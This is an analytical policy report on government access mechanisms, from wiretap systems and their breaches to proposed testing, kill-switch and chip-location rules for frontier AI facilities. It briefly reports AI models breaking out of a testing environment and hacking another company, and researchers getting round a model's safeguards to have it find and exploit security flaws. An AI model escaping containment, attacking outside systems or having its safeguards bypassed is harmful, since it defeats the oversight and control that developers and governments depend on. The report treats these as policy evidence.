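The US government had tried splitting keys in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, which divided each key between two federal agencies. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity and policy at Tufts University and one of the fifteen, described the result in *Foreign Influence on Americans’ Data Through the CLOUD Act* (Landau, 2025), her testimony to Congress about a British order to Apple. The two agencies would have had to check requests from some 17,000 police forces. AT&T sold 17,000 Clipper phones in a year, and the FBI bought 9,000 of them to try to create a market.

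Finally, a wiretap has to be secret, which makes it hard to test. Landau made this argument with Bellovin and Blaze when the FBI wanted to extend CALEA to internet telephony, and she quotes it in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024). A phone company can stay in business even if its wiretap software doesn't work, so it has little reason to pay for careful engineering. Few friendly outsiders see the software, and the people most likely to look for holes in it are criminals and spies, who will not report what they find.

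There is evidence that such systems are often badly made. In 2005 Blaze and his students made wiretapping equipment misidentify the numbers a phone was dialling and register that no call was in progress when one was. In 2010 Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, studied Cisco's published design for intercepting internet traffic and found that it let unauthorised people intercept communications. Several European carriers had already installed insecure versions. When Landau asked FCC officials in 2011 whether they considered how an attacker might approach CALEA switches, they took most of the meeting to understand the question, then said they had never thought about it.

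Landau's most striking evidence came from Dickie George, a former technical director at the NSA, who told her that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested for the Defense Department. That is alarming, but it doesn't show how much the tapping function contributed to the problems. Phone switches are very complicated, and the NSA might also have found problems in every switch without a tapping function. Landau does not say how serious the flaws were or how many were in the interception software.

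She also gives an example of a weakness that outlived the policy behind it. In the 1990s American companies could export products without a licence only if the encryption was weak. The government relaxed the rule in 2000, but web software kept the weak mode so that it could still connect to old browsers. In 2015 researchers found a way to trick a website and a browser into using the weak mode, even though both supported strong encryption, and then work out the key in about seven hours. Roughly 36% of servers were vulnerable, including those for the NSA's website and the FBI's page for tips. An access path built into widely used software could be as hard to remove as the weak mode, although export limits are not themselves an access path.

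Landau argues that adding access makes complex systems more complex, and therefore less secure. This is a judgement from experience, and she concedes that it "is not a mathematical theorem". How much security is lost depends on the system. Abelson and colleagues themselves thought phone and internet carriers were an easier case than apps, because carriers use similar equipment and are more likely to have the resources to fix flaws. Their argument is weaker against a mandate covering a few wealthy companies than against one covering hundreds of thousands of developers.

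### GCHQ's silent participant

The most specific reply from a government agency came from Levy and Robinson (2018), two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, they agreed with much of the criticism. They called government-controlled global key escrow "catastrophically dumb" and accepted that police could not expect access every time. They wanted an employee of the provider to take part in every authorised request, which would limit how often governments could use the access.

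Levy and Robinson proposed that a provider served with a warrant add the police to a conversation as it would any new group chat member, but suppress the notice that normally announces one. The provider can usually do this because it runs the identity system, which gives each phone the list of members and the keys to use. Messages would still be encrypted end to end, but the police would be among the recipients. Levy and Robinson thought this was no more intrusive than the crocodile clips that police once attached to phone lines.

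This is much better than escrow because there is no master key to steal, and an intruder who joined a chat would not automatically get earlier messages.

In *Exceptional Access*, Landau (2018) praised the principles but argued that the proposal broke them. A provider can hide a listener only by concealing how its system works or by violating its own published rules. She recalled that after the Guardian wrongly reported a backdoor in WhatsApp, some journalists and human rights workers considered moving to less secure services. Experts could reassure them only because WhatsApp had published its design. If a provider could add listeners secretly, experts could no longer give that reassurance.

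Levy and Robinson's partial answer is that users already trust the provider. An intruder who controls the identity system could already give a phone a false key, but a user who sees a notice about a new member or a changed key has some chance of catching the intruder. Under the proposal, providers would build and maintain a tool to suppress that notice. The intruders in Athens put much of their effort into building something similar. The provider would also need to know which accounts to tap, so it would hold a target list like the ones spies have sought from carriers.

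### The cost of lost evidence

Police and prosecutors start from a different problem. A judge has approved a search, and the evidence exists, but nobody can read it. Comey said the FBI wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and that designing access in from the start was safer than improvising it later. The bureau still holds roughly this position. James Baker, then its senior lawyer, was more cautious. He said at a panel reported by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that encryption had made investigations harder but the FBI did not intend to impose a particular solution. In 2019, after leaving the bureau, he wrote that public safety officials should embrace encryption because the threat from hackers had become so serious.

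It is hard to measure how much evidence police lose to encryption, because investigators cannot know what an unreadable message would have shown, and they may solve the case some other way. According to Abelson and colleagues, an FBI unit predicted in 1992 that within three years no more than 40% of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible. That did not happen, and police now have far more data than they did then. The failed prediction is only a weak reason to doubt similar forecasts, however, because encryption is now much more common. Landau points out that police can still use metadata and the many other electronic records people leave. These can show that two people spoke, but often not what they planned.

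Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who worked at the Justice Department during its 2016 dispute with Apple, raised a good objection to the claim that secure access is impossible. In a podcast debate with Landau, *Susan Landau and Alan Rozenshtein Debate End-to-End Encryption (Again!)* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), he noted that carmakers also used to say they could not meet emissions limits, but governments imposed the limits anyway and engineers found a way to meet them. Landau replied that nobody yet knows how to build secure complex systems, and that companies are slow to pay for repairs even when they know about a flaw. Compliance with emissions limits is also easier to check. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust, but a system with an undetected intruder can look exactly like a secure one, so a government that required secure access might have no reliable way to tell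 whether the access was secure.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways*, from a working group that included former officials, rejected two extreme positions as straw men: that people should stop looking for ways to provide access, and that police cannot protect the public without access to everything. The question was also unsettled in Congress, which in December 2026 was preparing to vote on a defence bill that could include the STOP CSAM Act. The act's sponsors present it as a measure against child sexual abuse material. *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes it as a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging.

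### What the intruders could have done anyway

*Is America's Cyber Weakness Self-Inflicted?* (Yuan, 2026) blames Salt Typhoon on poor maintenance, including weak passwords and obsolete equipment, rather than on government access. Intruders would have got into networks that badly maintained even without CALEA. Yuan still opposes new backdoors because they would be single points of failure.

A better way to assign blame is to imagine each case without the access function and ask what the intruders could still have done.

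Without the built-in wiretapping function, the intruders in Athens would have lost the software that copied calls, but they might still have managed. Levy and Robinson mention that many early digital exchanges carried out lawful taps through the conference-call feature, which phone companies offered for reasons unrelated to wiretapping. Programmers this skilled could perhaps have adapted such a feature, though they would have had to write more code and run a greater risk of causing a fault that drew attention.

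American law may help explain why Vodafone had that wiretapping function. In 2015, Reason magazine quoted security specialist Nicholas Weaver as saying that any phone switch sold in the United States must be able to tap many calls efficiently.

Even without Dual EC, Juniper's intruders could have added the master password that somebody put in its software. But they would have had to change the software much more to decrypt traffic without a trace. The suspected backdoor deserves much of the blame for that part of the damage, though no law required it.

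The forgers depended completely on companies' willingness to answer the police. But companies cannot ignore warrants or refuse every emergency request, so the main fault was the weak checks on who was asking.

Whether the Salt Typhoon hackers needed the wiretap systems depends on the kind of data they stole. They could have taken the call records from the carriers' ordinary systems, and they may not have needed the wiretap systems for the private communications either. In the podcast debate, Landau said the interception of texts appeared to be separate from the CALEA breach. Ordinary texts travel unencrypted over the channel that phone companies use to set up calls, so a hacker in that part of the network can read them.

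This claim was narrower than the one in her article from the previous month, which said the breach had "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA. She based that article on the first press reports, before an FBI official described how, at two victims, the hackers had reached the wiretap system from elsewhere in the network.

Her case is much stronger for the target lists. Phone companies kept such lists before CALEA, and in the 1980s a hacker, Kevin Poulsen, got into the wiretap databases of the Californian company PacBell. But in those days the records sat in a few work centres in each city. Landau thinks CALEA and the rules that followed made the lists easier to steal in several ways:

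- Carriers may send intercepted material to the police over the internet, where they once used leased lines that were easier to secure.
- Software does much of what company employees used to do, and hacking a system is easier than finding and corrupting an employee.
- A mobile carrier's main subscriber database, which covers hundreds of thousands of people, also records who is under a wiretap order.
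- Intermediary firms handle the deliveries for many small and medium carriers.

She says only that CALEA "appears" to have had these effects, because nobody has published the technical details. Mobile networks might have centralised their records even without the law, but a hacker in a country without CALEA would probably have found fewer names in any one place.

Removing built-in access would have made the least difference at Google and the FBI, because both would still have needed records of who was under surveillance, however they obtained the data. CALEA may have provided the intruders' route into the FBI's system, but the bureau has not said whether it did.

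On this evidence, access functions usually affect what intruders can take, and how quietly, more than whether they get in. In testimony quoted by Schneier, Blaze told Congress that something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable". He is probably right about the intrusion, but the loss of so many wiretap records in one campaign was less inevitable because it depended on how carriers stored them.

### How often does access fail?

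A list of failures can't show how common failures are. American carriers have been subject to CALEA for three decades, and many other countries have similar laws. Only two of the six cases, Athens and Salt Typhoon, involved intruders in a phone company's interception systems. A supporter of the laws could reasonably call that a good record. Even Abelson and colleagues described only a "small but troubling number of cases".

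The true number of break-ins is almost certainly higher. Landau says that when she testified to Congress in 2016, she was told that American intelligence agencies knew of others at CALEA and similar systems. She gives no details, so outsiders can't judge how many there were or how serious they were. Interception systems also hide what they do from most of the operator's own staff, and companies and governments both have reasons to keep quiet about a breach. If the intruders in Athens had left their software alone in January 2005, Vodafone might never have found it.

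Nobody knows what share of hijacks become public, but if it were one in ten, two known cases would suggest about twenty in all. The durations in the table have the same bias, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions, which have no end date. The best spies may stay hidden for much longer than "up to two years".

The risk of a break-in also grows with the number of access systems. Suppose that 50 companies each run one, and that each system has a 1% chance of being broken into each year, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 get through a year safely is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one break-in. Over ten years, that chance rises to more than 99%. To bring the group's yearly risk down to 1%, each company would have to reduce its own to about one in 5,000.

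The 1% figure is invented, and the sites are not really independent. Carriers buy the same routers with the same flaws, and Salt Typhoon moved from one carrier to another through the connections between them. Shared suppliers make the sites even less independent. Suppose one firm runs the access equipment for all 50 companies, and anyone who breaks into the firm gets into all of them.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one break-in | Yearly chance of losing all 50 | Average number of sites lost per year |
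|---|---|---|---|
| 50 independent sites, 1% risk each | 39% | Practically zero | 0.5 |
| All the risk comes from one shared supplier, 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Each site has its own 1% risk, plus the supplier's 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.0 |

A shared supplier can make break-ins much rarer if it replaces the risks at the separate sites, but each one then does far more damage. If it adds to those risks instead, the chance of at least one break-in hardly changes, but the average loss doubles. Real intermediaries probably fall between these two cases, since a specialist firm may have better security than a small phone company but is also a more attractive target. Landau suggested in 2024 that the Salt Typhoon compromise might have started at one of the intermediaries, but nothing published since confirms it.

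Which arrangement is safer depends on the harm. If each site holds only its own customers' data, having 50 separate systems limits the damage from any one break-in. If every site holds the same secret, a thief needs to succeed only once, so each additional site raises the chance that the secret is stolen.

### Making access safer

In written testimony to Congress, quoted on Muffett's blog, Blaze proposed measures short of repeal. He called for continuing security tests and said tapping functions should be off by default, rather than enabled in facilities with no active wiretaps. Yuan would require two people to authorise sensitive actions on a wiretap system, and would store login credentials in hardware that is harder to copy than a password.

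All of these would help against somebody who steals one administrator's login, as Salt Typhoon's hackers often did. They would do less against the intruders in Athens, who bypassed the normal controls and switched on a function that was supposed to be dormant. Turning the function off only partly protects against someone who can rewrite the exchange's software. Leaving it out until a warrant arrives would be safer, but the operator would then need a secure way to install it quickly, and intruders could attack that too.

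None of these designs would be secure against a capable intelligence service with years to look for a way in. Access that secure is probably not possible on any large network. Governments could still make access considerably safer than it was at American carriers in 2024, and could reduce the damage from a breach by keeping fewer records in one place.

### Lawful hacking

Police with a warrant can also exploit flaws that already exist in a suspect's device, which requires no built-in access. This is called lawful hacking. The best-known example followed a shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI obtained a court order for Apple to weaken the software protecting the gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and Comey insisted that only Apple could get the FBI into the phone. Then a contractor found a flaw and unlocked it.

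Unlike a mandated path, lawful hacking adds no new opening to everybody else's phone, and the phone company need not know who the target is. A foreign spy who wanted the list of targets would have to steal it from the police, though the FBI's 2026 breach suggests that may not be very hard. Lawful hacking is also expensive. In the debate, Rozenshtein recalled Comey saying the San Bernardino tool cost several times his own salary. The expense is a drawback for the police, but it discourages them from hacking people without a good reason.

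Levy and Robinson object that police who rely on hacking must keep a stock of flaws that manufacturers don't know about, while the same governments are under pressure to report flaws so that companies can fix them. "That seems daft," they wrote. Criminals can also find and use a flaw that the police keep secret, and police spending encourages a market that sells to other buyers. These problems are serious, but mandating access would not remove them. Intelligence agencies would still want flaws to use against foreign targets, and police would still need them for devices that the mandate did not cover.

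Rozenshtein used to doubt that hacking could give police enough access. He changed his mind largely because the FBI had complained so little for about five years, even as Apple kept improving the iPhone. The lack of complaints is some evidence for his new view, but Landau offered another explanation. Several people who had worked with her on the Carnegie Endowment's encryption project later took senior government jobs and may have restrained the complaints. She had also heard from people at the NSA that breaking into devices was getting somewhat harder.

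Small police forces are a more immediate problem, because a town like Holyoke, Massachusetts, cannot run its own forensic laboratory as New York or Los Angeles can. Landau wants the federal government to supply training and tools. That would be cheaper than rebuilding every communications network, but it would also give hacking tools to many more police forces, each of which would have to protect them. The public knows little about how federal agencies already use such tools. According to Law360's *Dems Seek GAO Review Of Federal Agencies Hacking Americans*, Senator Wyden and Representative Greg Casar have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out.

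## Laws and proposals that would give governments access to frontier AI facilities

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to expressly give a government the right to a copy of a frontier model's weights, or to a permanent connection into the facility that holds them. The EU can demand to test a model. Britain can secretly order a communications company to maintain a way of handing over data, and the legal definition of such a company may cover AI companies. Most American measures are voluntary or still before Congress.

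The table sorts the main measures by what a government would receive. Access is standing if it stays in place between uses.

| What the government gets | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Standing access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | Warrants and similar orders to AI companies | In force | No |
| User data | British technical capability notices | In force, but not known to have reached an AI company | Yes |
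| Ability to query a model | EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | No |
| Ability to query a model | US framework for testing before release | Voluntary; text still unpublished in October | No, up to 30 days per model |
| Ability to stop a model | EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | No |
| Ability to stop a model | US export controls | In force; used against Anthropic in June 2026 | No |
| Ability to stop a model | Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Introduced in July 2026 | No, the company would operate the switch |
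| Ability to block a release | Senate draft on frontier AI | Under negotiation in September 2026 | No |
| Physical entry or chip location | Chip Security Act | Under negotiation for the defence bill in November | Only if the government chooses automatic location checks |
| Copy of the weights | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | No connection, but the government could hold a copy |

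### User data, and Britain's order to Apple

AI companies usually store their users' conversations, and police can demand them much as they demand email. In October 2025 Forbes reported what appeared to be the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify someone from their ChatGPT prompts. Such an order covers particular accounts, and the access ends once the company has handed over the data. CALEA exempts information services, so it probably does not require AI companies to build in wiretap access before they receive an order.

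Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help with warrants for interception or hacking and with demands for metadata. The operator's duties can include "the removal by a relevant operator of electronic protection" that it applied itself. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists without the government's permission.

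Even with a notice in place, the authorities need a warrant or other authorisation each time they read anything. But this is still standing access, because the capability stays in place between warrants.

The best-known example is a secret British government order to Apple, which the Washington Post reported in February 2025. The order reportedly required Apple to make available iCloud backups protected by a feature called Advanced Data Protection, wherever in the world the customer lived. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' backups and can decrypt them when it receives a warrant, but customers who switch on this feature keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot read their backups.

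Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain that month instead of building a way around it. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a second order, limited to British customers. The British government does not confirm or deny individual notices, so most of what is known about the two orders comes from leaks, the tribunal and American officials.

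An AI company could probably receive such a notice too. The act's definition of a telecommunications service covers "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications" sent over a network. A company that stores people's conversations with a chatbot seems to fit, as does a cloud provider that hosts the chatbot. These conversations probably count as communications even though one party is a machine, because the act defines communications to include signals between a person and a thing. The definition of a telecommunications service would be harder to apply to a laboratory that trained models but offered no service to anyone.

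It is much less clear whether the government could use a notice to obtain weights, because they are not a message that anybody sent. However, a British hacking warrant can cover communications and "any other information" held on equipment, and a notice can require a company to be able to assist with such warrants. The government could argue that this includes weights, but it would still have to show that taking them was proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as national security. No British court appears to have ruled on the question. Nobody has publicly identified a notice to an AI company, but the secrecy rule means one could exist.

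### Testing a model

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest power to examine a frontier model. Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying with the act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause.

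The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets outside software send queries to a model and receive its answers, so an evaluator who uses one does not receive a copy of the model. Source code is the text of the programs that train and run the model. It does not include the weights, which the programs need to reproduce what the model does.

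The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is vaguer. Evaluators may want to study a model's internal workings, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and an ordinary API does not allow either. The Commission could argue that the phrase entitles it to this access, perhaps on the developer's own computers. A developer could reply that legislators would have listed weights beside source code if they had meant to include them.

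Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, so the EU gets access for one evaluation at a time. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and they may then have access too. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

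Government testing of AI models is voluntary in the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Google and Microsoft had agreed the month before to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

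The order also called for a framework under which developers could do three things, which the law firm Ropes & Gray lists in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026):

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

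The government's access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual property protection" requirements, among others. "Access" could mean queries through an API, supervised sessions at the developer's offices, or a copy of the weights. The framework should specify which, but it is not public.

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it remained secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear by then which models the framework covered and whether it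 stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

A 30-day test becomes standing access only if the developer leaves the connection open afterwards. But a company that releases a new model every few months would have to open and close the connection repeatedly, and both sides might find it easier to leave it in place. Only people who have read the framework know whether it forbids this.

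The order expressly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance, but Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the article's full title. That description would be fair if companies felt they could not release a model without going through the tests. The government had shown in June that it could make a release difficult.

### Stopping a model

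That month the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored access to the models.

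The government therefore stopped two frontier models without any technical access to them. It issued a legal order, and the company's staff carried it out. This works as long as the company obeys and can still switch the model off.

A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch". Its sponsor is Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and its co-sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could face up to $20 million a day.

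Days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's internal test had prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports the bill, said that no existing law guaranteed that companies could shut down a model that had escaped human control.

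As Roll Call describes the bill, DHS would give the order and the company would carry it out. The company would have to keep the switch ready at all times, but the government would have no connection to it. The bill leaves the detailed rules to CISA, which could change this arrangement and would also decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

The Hugging Face incident affected another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer runs it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on the bill. The American AI Security Act followed in September. Neither bill appears to have become law.

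Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, which would make the voluntary testing mandatory. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

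A power to block a model's release is weaker than a kill switch in one respect, because the developer can still run the model internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not yet released.

The EU already has a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. It can fine developers that do not comply. Like the American export controls, this power works through the company and does not require technical access to its systems.

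### A copy of the weights

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act makes the most explicit demand for model weights. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers could not deploy such a model without taking part.

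The bill would require developers to hand over, on request, whatever the department needed for the programme. This could include the system's underlying code, its training data and its "model weights or other adjustable parameters". Deploying a model in breach of the act would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill had not become law by December 2026.

The wording leaves open whether the department would inspect the weights at the developer's site or ask for a copy to test on its own machines. A copy would be a second set of weights that someone could steal.

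A developer can also give the government weights voluntarily. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for use by the nuclear weapons laboratories. It did so under a customer agreement that no law required.

### Physical inspections and chip location checks

The Chip Security Act concerns the processors that run AI models. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers import them legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the practice in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

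The act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", which could show whether somebody had diverted them. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the House sponsor. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
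- periodic statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still has all its chips;
- "ping-based location verification", in which a chip answers signals from a server at a known place;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the department considers reliable enough.

Only the third option would clearly create standing access, since the software that answers the server would stay on the chip. That access would reveal only the chip's approximate location. Audits would let inspectors enter data centres, but only during visits. The statements would give the government no access.

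The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would affect only frontier facilities that use American chips abroad.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. A data centre operator who knew when inspectors were coming could move anything they wanted to hide. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this is a sensible point about inspections in general, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

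A ping-based check works by measuring delay. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and a trusted server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km round trip, so the chip must be within 600 km of the server. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

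A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a signal even from a nearby chip. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that the chip is somewhere else. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to extract its secret identity key and use it to reply from another machine near the server.

Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, since its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. According to IAPS estimates reported by Transformer, the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers at IAPS thought that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. These are small sums for the AI chip industry, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

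### Nvidia's objection and the kill-switch clause

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, has resisted endorsing the act. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of its products in the summer of 2025, the company replied that they contained no backdoors for remote access or control. It said there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor, "only dangerous vulnerabilities that need to ..." (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia also worries that foreign customers may not buy chips that report to the US government.

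Supporters reply that a location check is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the act does not require either. They are right that the method described above is neither, since it cannot read the chip's data or turn the chip off. A check required by a public law would also not be secret. But it would still be a permanent function that responds to requests from outsiders, on chips in many countries, so Nvidia's objection to unnecessary openings has some force.

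The second part depends on a clause in the June 2026 text, under which nothing in the act may be construed "to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The act therefore does not oblige the department to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid the department to require one under another law. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers.

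A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), had slightly stricter wording on security. Its version of the clause covered mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The 2026 text covers only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it, which would give the department more room to accept some loss of security. But the 2026 text does require the department to study whether stronger mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities.

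The feasibility of the checks is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replied that Nvidia had called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on its H100 chips.

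Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act and has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The prototypes are better evidence than Foster's recollection because they show that the method works on some chips, though not that it would work reliably on all of them worldwide.

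### The act's progress through the defence bill

Members of both houses introduced the act in May 2025. The July draft extended the deadline for the first requirements from 180 days to one year after enactment. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) would add the act to that year's defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so the bill attracts proposals that might not pass alone.

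On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The version Rehman quotes from that session required a rule making companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. In the text Huizenga offered in June for the next defence bill, the rule "may include" such a requirement.

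MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate was stalled on its own version. In mid-November, senators were considering three chip-security bills for their version, including the Chip Security Act. Rehman expected the final text in December.

Foster wants to go further than a location check. His original plan, described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, would also have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Unlike a location check, this would give whoever controlled the licensing system a standing ability to stop the chips.

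## What the cases imply for facilities that hold frontier weights

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which intruders used a government's access to an AI facility to steal frontier model weights. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), presented to a congressional commission in April 2026, describes how China obtains American AI through smuggled chips, recruited researchers and Chinese models trained on the answers of American ones, but it describes no stolen weights. A theft could have gone unnoticed or unreported, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that weights are safe. Without such a case, though, the wiretap cases apply to AI facilities only by analogy.

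*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the nearest incident, which did not involve a government. In April 2026, an outside contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can close the account.

### How far the analogy holds

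Weights are at least as attractive to a spy service as a list of wiretaps. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that weights represent billions of dollars of research and are priority targets for foreign intelligence services. A system that gave a government access to a facility would carry unusual privileges, as a wiretap system does, and contractors would probably build or run part of it. The intruders who breached the FBI in 2026 came in through an internet provider's vendor.

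The comparison between wiretap systems and AI facilities is weaker on secrecy. Phone companies hide wiretaps even from their own security teams. A government that tests a model usually has no reason to hide the test from the developer, whose security team could monitor all traffic on the connection. The developer would lose that advantage if the government made the arrangement secret, as Britain does with technical capability notices, or let only a handful of employees know how the connection worked.

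AI facilities also differ from phone networks in number. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Such companies can afford good security, and inspectors could visit all of them. But a thief who breaks into just one AI facility may get the whole model, whereas breaking into a phone exchange gives access only to that exchange's calls.

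That loss would be permanent. Vodafone stopped the Athens taps by removing the rogue code, but nobody can recall a copied model. The damage would shrink as newer models appear. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders, so one theft might gain China months rather than years. Those months could matter a great deal if the stolen model could do AI research. An intruder who still had access could also come back for the next model.

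A wiretap has to send calls out of the network so that police can hear them. The most useful difference for AI facilities is that officials who want to test a model, check a developer's claims or stop a model in an emergency don't need its weights to leave the building.

### How well AI facilities resist state attackers

In 2024 RAND, a research organisation with long ties to American national security work, published a report on protecting weights. It identified 38 distinct ways of attacking them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's report also gave developers and officials a common scale of five security levels, defined by the attackers a system could probably stop. The table uses the wording of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

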